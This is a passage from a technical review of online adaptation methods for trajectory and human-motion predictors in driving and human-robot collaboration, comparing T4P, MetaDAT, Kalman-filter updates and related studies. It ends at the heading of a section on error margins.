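L1 adaptive control limits the error both during and after the transient period. In *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, Cao and Hovakimyan run a model of the machine alongside it and use the model's error to rapidly update estimates of the unknown parameters. Projection keeps the estimates within known limits, and a low-pass filter removes fast oscillations from the control signal. The difference between the resulting system and an ideal one whose controller uses the true parameters stays below γ/√Γ at every moment, where γ is a constant and Γ is the adaptation gain. Making Γ 100 times larger makes this limit ten times smaller.

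The proof requires a linear machine with a known structure, exact measurements of its state and a control input that the designer chooses. A pedestrian meets none of these conditions. The model in the proof also tracks the machine's current state, while a motion predictor forecasts several seconds ahead. If the tracker is noisy, a very high gain would make the weights follow the noise.

Later work extends the method to neural networks, but only for machines the designer controls. Cao and Hovakimyan's *Novel L1 Neural Network Adaptive Control Architecture With Guaranteed Transient Performance* (2007) covers uncertain nonlinear systems. *Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2024) proves a bound on the prediction error for a car's own sideways motion, but the bound does not apply to the cars around it.

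Abuduweili and Liu left analysis of the stability, convergence and boundedness of the EKF with the three safeguards to future work. Their 2023 error bound does not cover glitches or runaway weights, because it assumes that every stored path is correct and that the network's slope stays within a fixed limit after each update.

One guarantee does carry over, because it treats the predictors as black boxes and needs only a limit on their errors. *Adaptive prediction theory combining offline and online learning* combines N predictors in a weighted average. Each predictor's weight is proportional to exp(−aS), where S is its total squared error so far and a is a constant. If no error ever exceeds B and a is less than 1/(2B²), the average's total squared error is at most that of the best single predictor plus (ln N)/a. An engineer could apply this to a frozen predictor and its adapted copy. With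 B = 5 m and a just under 0.02, the average's total squared error would exceed that of the better predictor by at most about 35 m², or 0.0035 m² per forecast over 10,000 forecasts.

This guarantee limits the average error but not the peaks. Suppose the adapted predictor's error has been lower than the frozen one's by 0.5 m² per forecast over 600 forecasts, a total lead of 300 m². If a bad update then makes its error 9 m² higher per forecast, its average error stays lower than the frozen predictor's for another 33 forecasts, or more than three seconds at ten forecasts per second. Discounting older errors would shorten that delay, but the proof does not cover discounting.

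## Preparing the model before deployment so that it adapts quickly

The update rules and safeguards described so far start from a predictor trained only for accuracy. Two equally accurate predictors can respond very differently to the same update, so training can also be used to make later updates faster and safer.

### Why training for accuracy is not enough

Suppose the wrist predictor has two layers. The first multiplies the last movement, x, by c, and the second multiplies the result by w, so the forecast is wcx. If w = 1/c, the forecast is x, so every choice of c gives the same accuracy on the training data. But c determines how fast the predictor learns. A gradient step on w multiplies the error on its sample by 1 − ηc²x². With η = 0.005 and a 10 mm movement, the step leaves 99.5% of the error if c = 0.1, half of it if c = 1 and 2% if c = 1.4. If c = 3, the step overshoots and leaves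 an error 3.5 times as large in the opposite direction.

Meta-learning trains the model on many small adaptation tasks. In each task, the model is updated on a few samples and then tested on later ones. The test error depends on c, so minimising it favours a value of c at which the update improves later predictions. If the readings are noisy, the best c is below 1.4, because at 1.4 the update would correct the whole error, including the part caused by noise.

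Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaDAT* that a predictor trained only for accuracy adapts slowly and that its learned features soon deteriorate. Ivanovic and colleagues similarly say that recursive least squares on the last layer is generally useful only for adjusting to individuals within the same dataset, because the update plays no part in training. In Park and colleagues' tests, however, an EKF update of an unprepared last layer cut the error by up to 46% when the predictor moved from one driving dataset to another, so Ivanovic and colleagues' claim is too strong.

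### A last layer trained through its own updates

Ivanovic and colleagues modify Trajectron++, which forecasts one step at a time. They replace its last layer with weights w that can drift:

yₜ = Φ(xₜ)wₜ + εₜ,  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + νₜ.

Φ holds the features that the rest of the network computes, ε is the unpredictable part of the motion, and ν is the drift. The output is linear in w, so an ordinary Kalman filter can update the weights without the EKF's linear approximation. The gain has the same form as the EKF's, with Φ replacing the Jacobian, the covariance of ν replacing σ_q, and Σ_ε, the covariance of ε, replacing σ_r.

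The main novelty is the training procedure, which runs the filter along recorded tracks, scores the forecasts made with the updated weights, and backpropagates through all the filter's steps. It therefore learns the features and the noise covariances together, whereas an engineer using the EKF has to tune σ_r and σ_q by hand.

The network also predicts Σ_ε separately for each situation. Suppose uncertainty about the weights contributes a variance of 4 cm² to a forecast. On an open road, where the network predicts a noise variance of 4 cm², the filter corrects half of the error. At a junction, where the driver has several options and the predicted noise variance is 36 cm², it corrects only 10%, because an error there is weak evidence of the driver's habits.

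Each road user has separate weights, and the filter learns only from one-step errors. This limits the achievable accuracy, which Ivanovic and colleagues accept in exchange for an update that is fast, and exact for the model they assume.

On the 20 pairs of pedestrian scenes, adapting to the 3.2 seconds of observed motion lowered the average ADE from 0.63 to 0.59 m, though it raised the error in five of the pairs. The gains were larger when the filter kept learning from a person's track. When a model trained on Zara1, a pavement in Cyprus, ran on the Hotel scene, the method cut the median ADE by over 90% in the time that fine-tuning all the weights by gradient descent took to cut it by 40%. These percentages are probably shares of the gap to a model trained on the Hotel scene, because a 90% cut in the error itself would leave only about 5 cm over a 4.8-second forecast.

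Gradient descent on the last layer alone barely improved on no adaptation, so the Kalman update mattered more than the choice of layer. However, fine-tuning used a tenth of the original learning rate, which is common practice but may be too low for learning from a single track.

The second transfer was from nuScenes to Lyft. In one example, the forecasts fitted the true path better after half a second of new data and clustered tightly around it after one second. Fine-tuning the whole model online was slightly more accurate but too slow to run in real time. When a small set of recorded Lyft data was available in advance, the last-layer update overtook fine-tuning after 200 samples, and switching to gradient descent after 100 last-layer updates gave even better results. Part of the gain in this transfer came from correcting the difference in sampling rate.

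### Rebuilding hidden tracks and lanes

Updating only the last layer leaves the deeper features as they were, but updating deeper layers from a few delayed labels can damage them. T4P, the method that Park and colleagues published in 2024, gives the network a second task to protect those layers:

1. Before deployment, the network learns both to forecast and to rebuild hidden parts of a scene. The training hides the future tracks of some road users, the past tracks of the others and a random selection of lane segments.
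2. During use, the system waits until the full horizon has passed, so that it knows what every road user did.
3. It then updates all the layers to reduce the forecasting and rebuilding errors together.

The rebuilding task draws on lanes and neighbouring road users, so a single scene provides many more targets than the future paths alone.

Park and colleagues compared T4P with other methods on shifts between driving datasets. In the short-horizon tests, the models forecast three seconds from 0.9 seconds of history, and in the long-horizon tests, they forecast six seconds from two. The table gives the mean minADE over three shifts of each kind.

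| Method | What changes during use | Short horizon (m) | Long horizon (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| DUA | Normalisation statistics | 1.050 | 1.142 |
| TENT, using labels | Normalisation layers | 1.023 | 0.924 |
| EKF | Last layer | 0.691 | 0.913 |
| Ivanovic method, adaptation off | Nothing | 2.137 | 1.576 |
| Ivanovic method, adaptation on | Last layer | 0.985 | 1.311 |
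| T4P | All layers and a token per road user | 0.421 | 0.774 |

(The three individual short-horizon results for the EKF average 0.681, so the printed 0.691 is probably a misprint.)

T4P's error was 56% lower than the frozen model's on the short horizon and 20% lower on the long one. Over all 13 shifts in the T4P supplement, the reductions were 42% and 18%, and T4P was the most accurate method on 12 of them.

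T4P achieved its largest gain on a model that started with a high error. The model was trained on INTERACTION, a dataset of busy junctions and roundabouts, and T4P reduced its short-horizon error on Lyft from 1.391 m when frozen to 0.391 m. A frozen model trained on nuScenes had an error of only 0.233 m on the same data, so choosing better training data would have reduced the error more than adaptation did. Combining the two reduced it further, with T4P lowering the nuScenes model's error to 0.155 m.

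The rebuilding task makes little difference if only the decoder is updated. On the long-horizon shift from nuScenes to Lyft, it lowered the minADE by only 0.005 m, to 0.859 m. Updating every layer with the task lowered the minADE to 0.776 m, whereas updating every layer without it made the model worse, as noted earlier. On the shift from INTERACTION to Lyft, adapting to the rebuilding error alone cut the minADE from 1.553 to 0.842 m. Adapting to the forecasting error alone cut it to 0.674 m, and adapting to both cut it to 0.391 m.

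Unlike the EKF, T4P was also fast enough for the short-horizon tests, exceeding the required ten frames per second on a workstation graphics card even when it updated at every opportunity. Updating at only one opportunity in 20 raised its speed to 24.2 frames per second, but also raised its error from 0.39 to 0.81 m, slightly above the EKF's 0.75 m.

### A memory for each road user

T4P uses the same network weights for all road users, so to represent individual habits it gives each one a token, a list of 128 adjustable numbers that the network adds to its internal summary of that user's track. A newly detected car starts with the average token for vehicles, and the updates then change its token along with the shared weights. When a scene ends, the system averages the tokens for each class of road user and uses the averages as starting values in the next scene.

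Tokens for 20 cars take up about 10 kilobytes, while separate EKF covariance matrices would need gigabytes. However, if the tracker loses a car and gives it a new identity, the car's token starts again from the average.

Removing the tokens raised the minADE from 0.391 to 0.581 m on the short-horizon shift from INTERACTION to Lyft, and from 0.776 to 0.932 m on the long-horizon shift from nuScenes to Lyft. Park and colleagues then cut the Lyft scenes short to see how much the benefit depends on time:

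| Average scene length | minADE without tokens (m) | minADE with tokens (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.581 | 0.391 |
| 9.7 s | 0.629 | 0.484 |
| 3.1 s | 0.752 | 0.751 |

The published algorithm updates a token once per horizon, so a three-second scene leaves almost no time to use what a token has learned. This fits the earlier estimate that adaptation cannot help with a car that is in view for less time than the predictor needs to learn. In the 20-second result, some of the gain may come from the tokens' high learning rate (0.5, against 0.01 for the network's weights) rather than from capturing individual habits. Sharing one fast-learning token among all cars would test this.

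Per-person memory predates T4P. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a method by Moon and Seo that meta-learns a vector for each user in human-robot interaction.

### Why the Ivanovic method lost to a frozen model

In T4P's long-horizon tests, the Ivanovic method had an error of 1.311 m, compared with 0.965 m for a frozen model. The two papers tested different predictors, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Ivanovic and colleagues' own results.

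Park and colleagues attached the adaptive last layer to their own network, ForecastMAE. With adaptation off, the combined model's error was already 1.576 m. Adaptation reduced it by 17%, about the same as T4P's 18% improvement over its own unadapted network. Most of the deficit therefore came from changing the network.

Ivanovic and colleagues' decoder predicts one step at a time, and they report that this recurrent structure and the adaptive layer reinforce each other. ForecastMAE outputs the whole path at once. It also learns six distinct candidate paths, whereas the Ivanovic method draws random samples from a probability distribution. Park and colleagues attribute the poor starting point to this sampling. The minADE metric adds to the disadvantage because it scores only the best path. If one car in ten turns at a junction, six random samples will contain no turn 53% of the time, while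 a network trained to spread its six paths can reserve one for the turn.

The adaptive layer also had less data to learn from in these tests. It used only the current track, which contains four one-step movements (two seconds at two readings per second), while T4P and the EKF learned from complete six-second futures. Park and colleagues also converted both datasets to the same sampling rate, which removed the mismatch that the Ivanovic method had partly been correcting on Lyft.

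Poor tuning is a weaker explanation. Park and colleagues took the settings from the Ivanovic method's published code for the nuScenes-to-Lyft transfer, and the method's long-horizon error there was still 1.462 m, against 1.122 m for the frozen model. But they were proposing a competing method, T4P, and had no particular incentive to redesign a rival's network until it worked well. Even so, the Ivanovic method beat T4P on the short-horizon shift from Lyft to Waymo, with an error of 0.414 m against 0.515 m.

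The comparison is good evidence that an engineer cannot simply attach this layer to any predictor, but weak evidence that the method makes Trajectron++ worse than a frozen model. A fairer test would run the original Ivanovic model, frozen and adapted, alongside T4P on the same data, and would score the most likely path as well as the best of six. With any method, engineers should compare the modified predictor with the original while adaptation is off, because any accuracy lost through the modification affects every road user from the first forecast.

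### Pre-training on simulated updates

MetaDAT keeps T4P's network, rebuilding task and tokens, but changes the starting weights and the update rule. It takes a network already trained for accuracy and continues training as follows:

1. Treat each recorded driving scene as a separate exercise and make a temporary copy of the weights for it.
2. Update the copy four times on samples from that scene, in the order in which they occurred.
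3. Measure the copy's error after the last update.
4. Add up these errors over four scenes and move the original weights in the direction that reduces the total.

Computing the last step exactly requires second derivatives, because it means differentiating through the updates. MetaDAT uses an approximation that omits them and needs less computation. The exercises come from scenes within one dataset, so they simulate moving to a new street more closely than moving to a new country.

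During use, MetaDAT adjusts the learning rate α of each layer separately. In its simplest form, the rule is

αₚ = αₚ₋₁ + γ gₚ₋₁ · gₚ₋₂,

where g is the gradient at each update and γ is a small constant. If two successive gradients point the same way, the steps have been too short and α rises. If they point in opposite directions, the last step overshot and α falls. In practice, the method averages over eight updates to steady the result.

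Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared MetaDAT with both T4P's published results and their own rerun of T4P. The table gives minADE. The frozen model is T4P's network without adaptation.

| Trained on → tested on | Horizon | Frozen (m) | T4P, published (m) | T4P, rerun (m) | MetaDAT (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft → nuScenes | 3 s | 0.506 | 0.357 | 0.408 | 0.332 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.472 | 0.336 | 0.343 | 0.305 |
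| Waymo → nuScenes | 3 s | 0.374 | 0.323 | 0.284 | 0.266 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.108 | 0.776 | 0.711 | 0.648 |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.398 | 1.254 | 1.260 | 1.177 |

On average, MetaDAT's error was about 13% lower than the T4P rerun's on the short horizon and 7% lower on the long one. The two sets of T4P results differ by up to 14% on a single shift, so a gain of this size could easily depend on the implementation. But MetaDAT beat the better of the two T4P results on each of the five shifts, by 6% to 9%.

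The minADE values for the EKF and the Ivanovic method are identical to those in T4P's supplement, so these results are not an independent check on T4P's comparison. Two final-displacement errors also appear to be miscopied, such as 1.954 m where the supplement has 0.954 m.

Most of MetaDAT's gain came from pre-training on simulated exercises. Averaged over two distribution shifts, this pre-training alone lowered the error by 8%, adjustable learning rates alone by 5%, and extra updates on hard samples alone by 1%. All three together lowered it by 12.5%.

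The learning rate matters because a bad choice can make an adapted predictor worse than a frozen one. These are the errors on the shift from nuScenes to Waymo for three starting values:

| Method | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4P | 0.518 m | 0.343 m | 0.393 m |
| T4P with adjustable rates | 0.452 m | 0.337 m | 0.350 m |
| MetaDAT | 0.407 m | 0.305 m | 0.341 m |

With a starting learning rate of 0.01, T4P's error was higher than the frozen model's 0.472 m, while MetaDAT's was still lower. The main results used 0.001 for some shifts and 0.01 for others. An engineer deploying to a new city would not know in advance which to choose, so MetaDAT's tolerance of a bad starting rate may matter more than its few per cent of extra accuracy.

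The hard-sample rule carries a risk that these tests do not measure: it could adapt the model to tracking glitches. MetaDAT makes extra updates on any sample whose error is more than three standard deviations above the recent average. If errors follow a bell curve, that selects about the highest 0.13%, nearly the same samples that Abuduweili and Liu's rule discards as anomalies above the 99.9% quantile. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on accurate tracking. Because the rule's average gain is about 1%, engineers could omit it on a vehicle with noisy tracks and lose very little.

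MetaDAT adapts quickly only in comparison with other methods that update the whole model. Given 2,000 samples from Waymo, it had an error of 0.327 m, compared with 0.350 m for T4P. At ten readings per second, 2,000 samples is more than three minutes of driving, so the result is weak evidence of how MetaDAT performs in the first few seconds with a new driver.

### Updating fewer numbers

Preparation can also reduce the computation each update needs by limiting in advance which numbers may change. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025), which models a vehicle's own motion, learns several versions of the last layer before deployment. During use, it adapts only the proportions in which it mixes them and a small offset. With eight versions, 64 features and two outputs, it adjusts ten numbers instead of the 128 in a full last layer.

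*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole network. An extended Kalman filter updates a short list of numbers, and a second network expands that list into the full set of weights. Training simulates sequences of changing data and optimises the second network for accuracy after each update. The size of the filter's covariance matrix depends only on the length of the list, so 32 numbers would need 1,024 entries, however large the full network is. The method was tested on wireless receivers and image classification, and its value for motion prediction is still unknown. The second network can produce only the kinds of weight change that the training sequences required.

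*Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (2025) prepares whole predictors instead. It trains one on data from each of three cities, adds a rule-based predictor, and adjusts only their weights as it observes the true motion. Because the predictors never change, a bad update can favour the wrong one but cannot damage what any of them learned.

*Real-time Online Learning Trajectory Prediction via Efficient Latent Predictor* (Peng, Chaudhary and Yin, 2026) trains a predictor to match an encoded version of the future path, and updates it through a small added module. On shifts between nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft, it reports errors about 9.9% lower than those of earlier online methods, with up to 54% less time spent on updates. If the encoder and the predictor both learn to output the same constant, the training error falls to zero and the updates have no effect. This is a known hazard of training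 against an encoded target, and *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) describes it for robot control. Engineers who use such a method should check that the encoded targets still differ between scenes.

After a sudden change, resetting to meta-learned weights is also better than resetting to weights trained only for accuracy on the training data, because meta-learned weights improve more in a few updates. *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach* (2024) tested this on a vehicle driving over rubber mats, resetting to the meta-learned weights whenever it detected a change of surface. Both this method and plain gradient descent beat a fixed model, and the resets helped most while the vehicle turned on the mats. *Meta-Continual Mobility Forecasting for Proactive Handover Prediction* (2025) instead updates only when a running average of the error rises well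 above its usual level, and each update also pulls the weights back towards their meta-learned starting values. This reduces drift during quiet periods, but the predictor cannot respond until the error has already risen.

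## Adapting a predictor to a person who works beside a robot

A robot at a shared workbench tracks the same person for hours. At 20 readings per second, an hour supplies 72,000 labelled positions of one wrist, while a car in view for 20 seconds at 10 readings per second supplies 200. Priisalu, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2023), in *Personalized Pose Forecasting*, point out that popular benchmarks for human motion leave out this long exposure to one person.

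Workbench forecasts are also shorter than road forecasts, at most two seconds in the studies below compared with three to eight, so complete labels arrive sooner. Most of the movement is in the arms and hands. Because the worker repeats a few known actions, some predictors take the name of the current action as an input.

The main disadvantage is that the training data contain few people. The three datasets that Liu and colleagues used in 2026 have 20, 17 and 9 subjects. Ruixuan Liu explains in a 2021 master's thesis on predicting human behaviour that recordings covering every situation are expensive because people differ and change over time. *PrediFlow* (2025), which forecasts the motion of people taking products apart with a robot, had to rely on a single custom dataset for the same reason. A new worker may therefore move unlike anyone in the training data. *Adaptive Task Scheduling for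 an Assembly Task Coworker Robot* describes a robot that delivers parts and tools. An earlier version of the robot needed new data and a new model whenever the worker changed, and online learning removed that step.

Workers also change with practice and fatigue, and they respond to the robot. A predictor can learn the slow changes through weight updates. It can account for the responses by taking the robot's motion as an input, since that motion is known at every moment.

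### Tests on recorded wrist motion

*Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* used a Kinect depth camera to record the right wrist during two desktop computer assembly jobs, fitting memory modules and fitting a disk, with 50 recordings of each. The network trained on 80% of the recordings, which left 20 for testing. Its inputs were the job's name and the last three wrist positions, and recursive least squares updated its last layer.

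Adaptation reduced the mean squared error from 16.4 to 12.0 cm², or the root mean squared error from about 4.0 to 3.5 cm. The paper does not give the number of people recorded. Because the data were split by recording, the test mostly measured adaptation to another repetition of a familiar job, not to a new worker.

The best forgetting factor on these data was 0.9998, which means a sample takes almost three minutes to lose half its weight. Rapid drift would have favoured a lower value, so the update probably corrected a roughly constant error in the trained network. Some of the error peaks occurred because Cheng and colleagues ran the recordings one after another, and the wrist's velocity jumped between the end of one and the start of the next.

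In 2019, Abuduweili and colleagues tested adaptation to a different person. The task was making a birthday card, divided into 12 actions such as reaching for the glue or writing the greeting. Actor A performed each action 50 times, and 40 of these recordings were used for training. Actor B performed each action ten times, which gave 120 test recordings. The network used one second of wrist motion to predict the next half second and to identify the action. All the objects had fixed positions, so the wrist's path was enough to identify the action.

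Before any adaptation, a single network trained for both tasks had a squared error of 5.5 cm² and identified 93.0% of the actions, compared with 5.9 cm² and 89.9% for separate networks. Updating the joint network's encoder online then produced the 28% reduction in squared error reported earlier, which lowered the error in distance from about 2.3 to 2.0 cm.

The paper does not report the network's error on actor A's held-out recordings, so we can't tell how much of its error on actor B came from the difference between the two people and how much it would have made on anyone. Each update took 0.3 seconds, too slow to keep up with the camera, which delivered six new readings in that time. Abuduweili and colleagues had not yet connected the predictor to a robot.

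Liu and Liu (2021), in *Human Motion Prediction Using Adaptable Recurrent Neural Networks and Inverse Kinematics*, extended the forecast to the whole arm and up to two seconds ahead. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that put the hand at a given point. They updated the model online with a modified Kalman filter. In situations unlike the training data, the maximum error stayed under 4 cm, 70% lower than with other methods, which implies a maximum of about 13 cm for the other methods. A maximum reveals more about transient errors than the averages reported in most other studies. When the arm was partly hidden from the camera, the elbow forecasts varied 20% less and the wrist forecasts were unaffected.

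### Prediction and adaptation with a working robot

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to showing whether adaptation matters to the robot's work. An industrial arm had to fetch a disk and a memory module while a person performed one of four hand motions in the same space. The robot planned a new path whenever it predicted that it would come too close to the person.

One person took part, first performing 30 nine-second training examples of each motion without the robot. The test then compared four predictors with a baseline in which the robot used no forecasts, with 20 trials of each motion in each condition, 400 in all. The experimenters told the person not to respond to the robot unless safety required it. This made the trials repeatable but excluded the mutual adjustment of real collaboration.

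The published paper gives a sampling rate of 5 Hz, so its three-step forecasts cover 0.6 seconds. A preprint by Zhao and colleagues gives an update rate of about 20 Hz, which would make the horizon the 0.15 seconds mentioned earlier. The errors of 12 to 47 cm are easier to understand at 5 Hz, because a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 60 cm in 0.6 seconds.

The safety score is the distance between the person and the robot, averaged over the trial. The efficiency score is the robot's average distance from its target in an undisturbed run, divided by its average distance from the target in the trial, so a score of 1 means the person did not delay the robot.

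| Predictor | Average error (cm) | Safety score (m) | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Linear, frozen | 46.8 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Network, frozen | 23.0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Linear, adapted | 14.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Network, adapted | 12.1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The best evidence for adaptation comes from comparing the frozen and adapted networks. The robot stayed about 0.55 m from the person with either network, but its efficiency was 37% higher with the adapted one. With better forecasts, the robot could return to its task sooner after the person moved away. Adaptation had no measurable effect on the safety score. Zhao and colleagues' significance tests support the efficiency gain from adaptation and the safety gain from prediction.

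Their claim that adaptation restored efficiency to the level without prediction is overstated. The robot scored 0.66 without forecasts and 0.55 with the adapted network. Applying the paper's t-test to its published means and variances gives t ≈ 8, so the difference is statistically significant. However, the robot without forecasts achieved its efficiency by staying an average of 0.26 m from the person, below the 0.3 m that Zhao and colleagues consider the minimum safe distance.

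The frozen linear model had the worst forecasts but the highest safety score, because its errors made the robot keep away from the person. This also explains its low efficiency. A high average distance can therefore result from inaccurate forecasts. The average can also hide a brief close approach, which is the event a safety test most needs to detect.

Lower prediction error did not always produce better collaboration. The adapted network's forecasts were 16% more accurate than the adapted linear model's, but its efficiency was slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance (t ≈ 1.7).

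Zhao and colleagues attribute the frozen network's errors to changes in human motion over time. The same person supplied both the training and test data, so differences between individuals cannot be the cause. But the person may have moved differently with a robot in the workspace, or the network may have fitted the 120 training recordings poorly. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

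### What a small number of people can show

Zhao and colleagues argue that one subject was enough because that person's movements were already diverse. The 80 trials per condition show that the effect was repeatable for that person, but they do not measure how much it varies between people, and a very small p-value does not change this.

If adaptation helps all n people in a test, the share of workers it fails to help could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That is 95% for one person, 53% for four and 14% for 20.

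For *Fast User Adaptation for Human Motion Prediction in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Moon and Seo (2021) had 20 people play virtual air hockey with a hand-held device. A robot pushed the device to guide them, and they could follow or resist. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and produced about 76,000 time steps of data. The model predicted only the hand's next position, because the robot's guidance depended on the opponent's play and could not be known further ahead.

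Moon and Seo trained on 16 people and tested on the other four, repeating this five times so that everyone served as a test subject. For each new person, the model adapted to 1,000 time steps, about a minute of the session. Most of the model stayed fixed, while 32 numbers represented the individual. A separate network estimated starting values for these numbers from the person's data, and five gradient steps refined them.

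| Method | Reduction in squared error compared with the frozen model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 2% |
| Meta-learned model, adapting the last layer only | 6% |
| Meta-learned model, adapting all weights | 8% |
| Moon and Seo's 32 numbers per person | 19% |

The 19% reduction corresponds to a reduction of about 10% in distance. Ordinary fine-tuning ran for only five steps at one learning rate, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Still, like the driving studies, the results show that preparation before deployment makes a few updates much more useful.

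The study also suggests that personal style was fairly stable within a session. Moon and Seo adapted the 32 numbers separately to 50 batches of data from each person. When they plotted the results, batches from the same person clustered together, apart from those of other people. They did not test for gradual drift within the clusters, and an hour of a game is shorter than a factory shift. They report average errors rather than each person's, so the results do not show whether adaptation made the forecasts worse for anyone.

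### Confusing errors in the weights with errors in the path

A robot needs to know how far a forecast may be wrong as well as the forecast itself. Cheng and colleagues estimate this at every step from two quantities. X_θ is the mean squared error of the weights, and X_x is the mean squared error of the predicted path:

X_x = Φ X_θ Φᵀ + Var(w),

where Φ holds the network's features and w is random noise. They then calculate the next X_θ from the current X_x, the current X_θ and the gain. Each estimate therefore depends on the other. The error that the camera actually measures enters only indirectly, through an estimate of how fast the true weights are changing. That rate is unknown, so the method substitutes the average of its own recent weight changes.

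*A “Look-Backward-and-Forward” Adaptation Strategy of NN Model Parameters* (2021) argues that this circular calculation gives an inaccurate uncertainty, which could make collaboration unsafe.

The earlier example of a worker whose reach differs from the training data by a distance θ shows the problem. With a gain of 0.1 and tracking noise of 10 mm, Cheng and colleagues' formulas give a 95% range that settles at about ±20 mm around each forecast. The worker then picks up a longer tool, which shifts the reach by 80 mm. After five updates, the forecast is still wrong by about 47 mm. If the method averages its last ten weight changes, the calculated range has grown only to about ±27 mm, so the true position is well outside it.

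The remedy works in two stages:

1. **Look backward.** Take a forecast from a few steps ago, whose true outcome is now known, and calculate how wrong the weights must have been to cause that error. In the example, a miss of 80 mm means that θ was wrong by 80 mm.
2. **Look forward.** Apply the weight updates made since then. Five updates have moved θ by 33 mm, so the remaining error is 47 mm, which is correct.

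The calculation restarts from a recent measured error each time, so old mistakes in the uncertainty estimate do not accumulate. *A "Look-Backward-and-Forward" Adaptation Strategy for Assessing Parameter Estimation Error* (2022), the later journal version, extends the method from a single point to the position and orientation of a rigid body. Both papers report that the method was effective in tests on three-dimensional human movements.

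The backward step is exact here because there is only one weight and no noise. In the small wrist network, each output has 41 weights, and many combinations of weight errors could have caused the same prediction error, so the method needs another assumption to choose between them. Tracking noise also causes problems because a misread position looks like an error in the weights. The method also cannot detect a change that happened after the last measured outcome.

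### Personalising from video before work starts

A company could instead record a worker before the robot starts and train the predictor on those recordings. Shimbo, Taketsugu and Ukita (2025), in *Human Motion Prediction via Test-domain-aware Adaptation*, do this with ordinary video, which is much cheaper than motion capture:

1. Detect the person in each frame and locate the joints in the image.
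2. Fit a three-dimensional mesh of a human body to them.
3. Calculate joint positions from the mesh, using the same joint definitions as the motion-capture training data.
4. Correct the length of each limb segment, since the estimated body size varies from frame to frame.
5. Add the resulting motion to the training data.

Shimbo and colleagues used Human3.6M, a dataset of seven people performing 15 actions, with five people for training, one for validation and one for testing. They left each action out of the motion-capture training data in turn, added video of the test subject performing it once, and tested the model on a second performance.

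| Extra training data | Error at 80 ms (mm) | Error at 400 ms (mm) | Error at 1 s (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.18 | 47.30 | 88.80 |
| Video of the test subject | 9.18 | 46.91 | 88.56 |
| Motion capture of the same performance | 8.99 | 46.17 | not reported |

The video reduced the error at 400 milliseconds by 0.4 mm, or 0.8%. Even perfect recordings of the same performance would have reduced it by only 1.1 mm, so better pose estimation cannot add much in this setup. Forecasts improved for complex actions such as walking a dog but worsened for ordinary walking. The video introduced a new action as well as a new person, so the small gain may not come from personalisation. With one test subject and such small differences, the experiment shows that the procedure is feasible but not that it is useful.

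The alternative is to keep training the predictor while the robot works. Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Personalizable Forecasting of 3D Human Poses*, optimise a full-body predictor further for each new person and report significant improvements for unseen subjects. Shimbo and colleagues object that this method assumes accurate motion capture during use and that repeated retraining is too slow for real-time work. HoCoTTA, a later method by Cui and colleagues, reduces the retraining by updating only the weights specific to the new conditions. Its largest gains were under continuous drift.

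Recording in advance has an advantage over both alternatives because an engineer can test the personalised model before the robot moves. But it cannot capture changes in the worker's movement that begin later, or how the worker moves around a robot unless the recording includes one.

### Using the robot's motion as an input

AINet, the network that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, takes the past motion of both the person and the robot. One branch forecasts the person and another forecasts the robot. The network calculates two sets of features from their interaction. Local features describe details such as the distance between a hand and the gripper, and global features describe the overall situation, such as the two approaching each other. It then combines them as

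αL + βG, with α + β = 1,

where L and G are the local and global features. A small network recalculates α and β from the current situation, so that local detail can count for more when the person is close to the robot.

The paper calls this weighting adaptive, but α and β are outputs of the network, not trained weights. Liu and colleagues describe no weight updates during use, so AINet is a frozen predictor. It can respond immediately to situations like those in its training data, but it does not learn from its errors with a particular worker.

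Knowing the robot's motion helped modestly. AINet's average error was lower than that of a simpler version that received only the person's motion, by 2% on both workbench datasets and by 4% on HARPER, in which people interact with a four-legged robot. On HARPER, using fixed values of α and β raised the average error by 2%. The benefit also depends on the network. When Liu and colleagues gave the robot's motion to seven existing predictors, all seven became less accurate on HARPER.

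The tests on HARPER used five people whom the network had not seen in training. The average error one second ahead was 100 mm, but it varied greatly with the action:

| Action on HARPER | Error at 1 s, person only (mm) | Error at 1 s, person and robot (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in a circle, then avoiding the robot | 43 | 40 |
| Walking, then avoiding the robot to the right | 80 | 76 |
| Walking, then colliding with the robot sideways | 193 | 183 |
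| Walking, then colliding with the robot backwards | 224 | 209 |

The errors are highest in the collisions, where an accurate forecast would be most valuable. Liu and colleagues suggest modelling the transitions between movements explicitly and adding more examples of them to the training data. Online adaptation is unlikely to help much with a single collision, because the movement ends before the predictor has a complete label. It could help with a worker who makes the same abrupt movement many times a day, but only if the predictor retains what it learned from those movements during the long stretches of ordinary motion between them.

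## Passing the remaining error on to the planner

After a sudden change, every predictor is briefly wrong, because it has to observe an error before it can learn from it. The planner can allow for this if each forecast comes with an error margin, the distance from the forecast position within which the true position should lie. A robot that must stay 0.5 m from a person then stays 0.5 m plus the margin away from the forecast position. As long as the person is within the margin of that position, the robot is at least 0.5 m from them.

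A miss occurs when a person's true position falls outside the margin, and a margin is calibrated if misses occur as often as intended. With a 10% target and ten forecasts per second, a calibrated margin misses about once a second for each person. Most misses are harmless because the robot is not near the person, but several in a row leave the robot unprotected.

### Margins from the covariance

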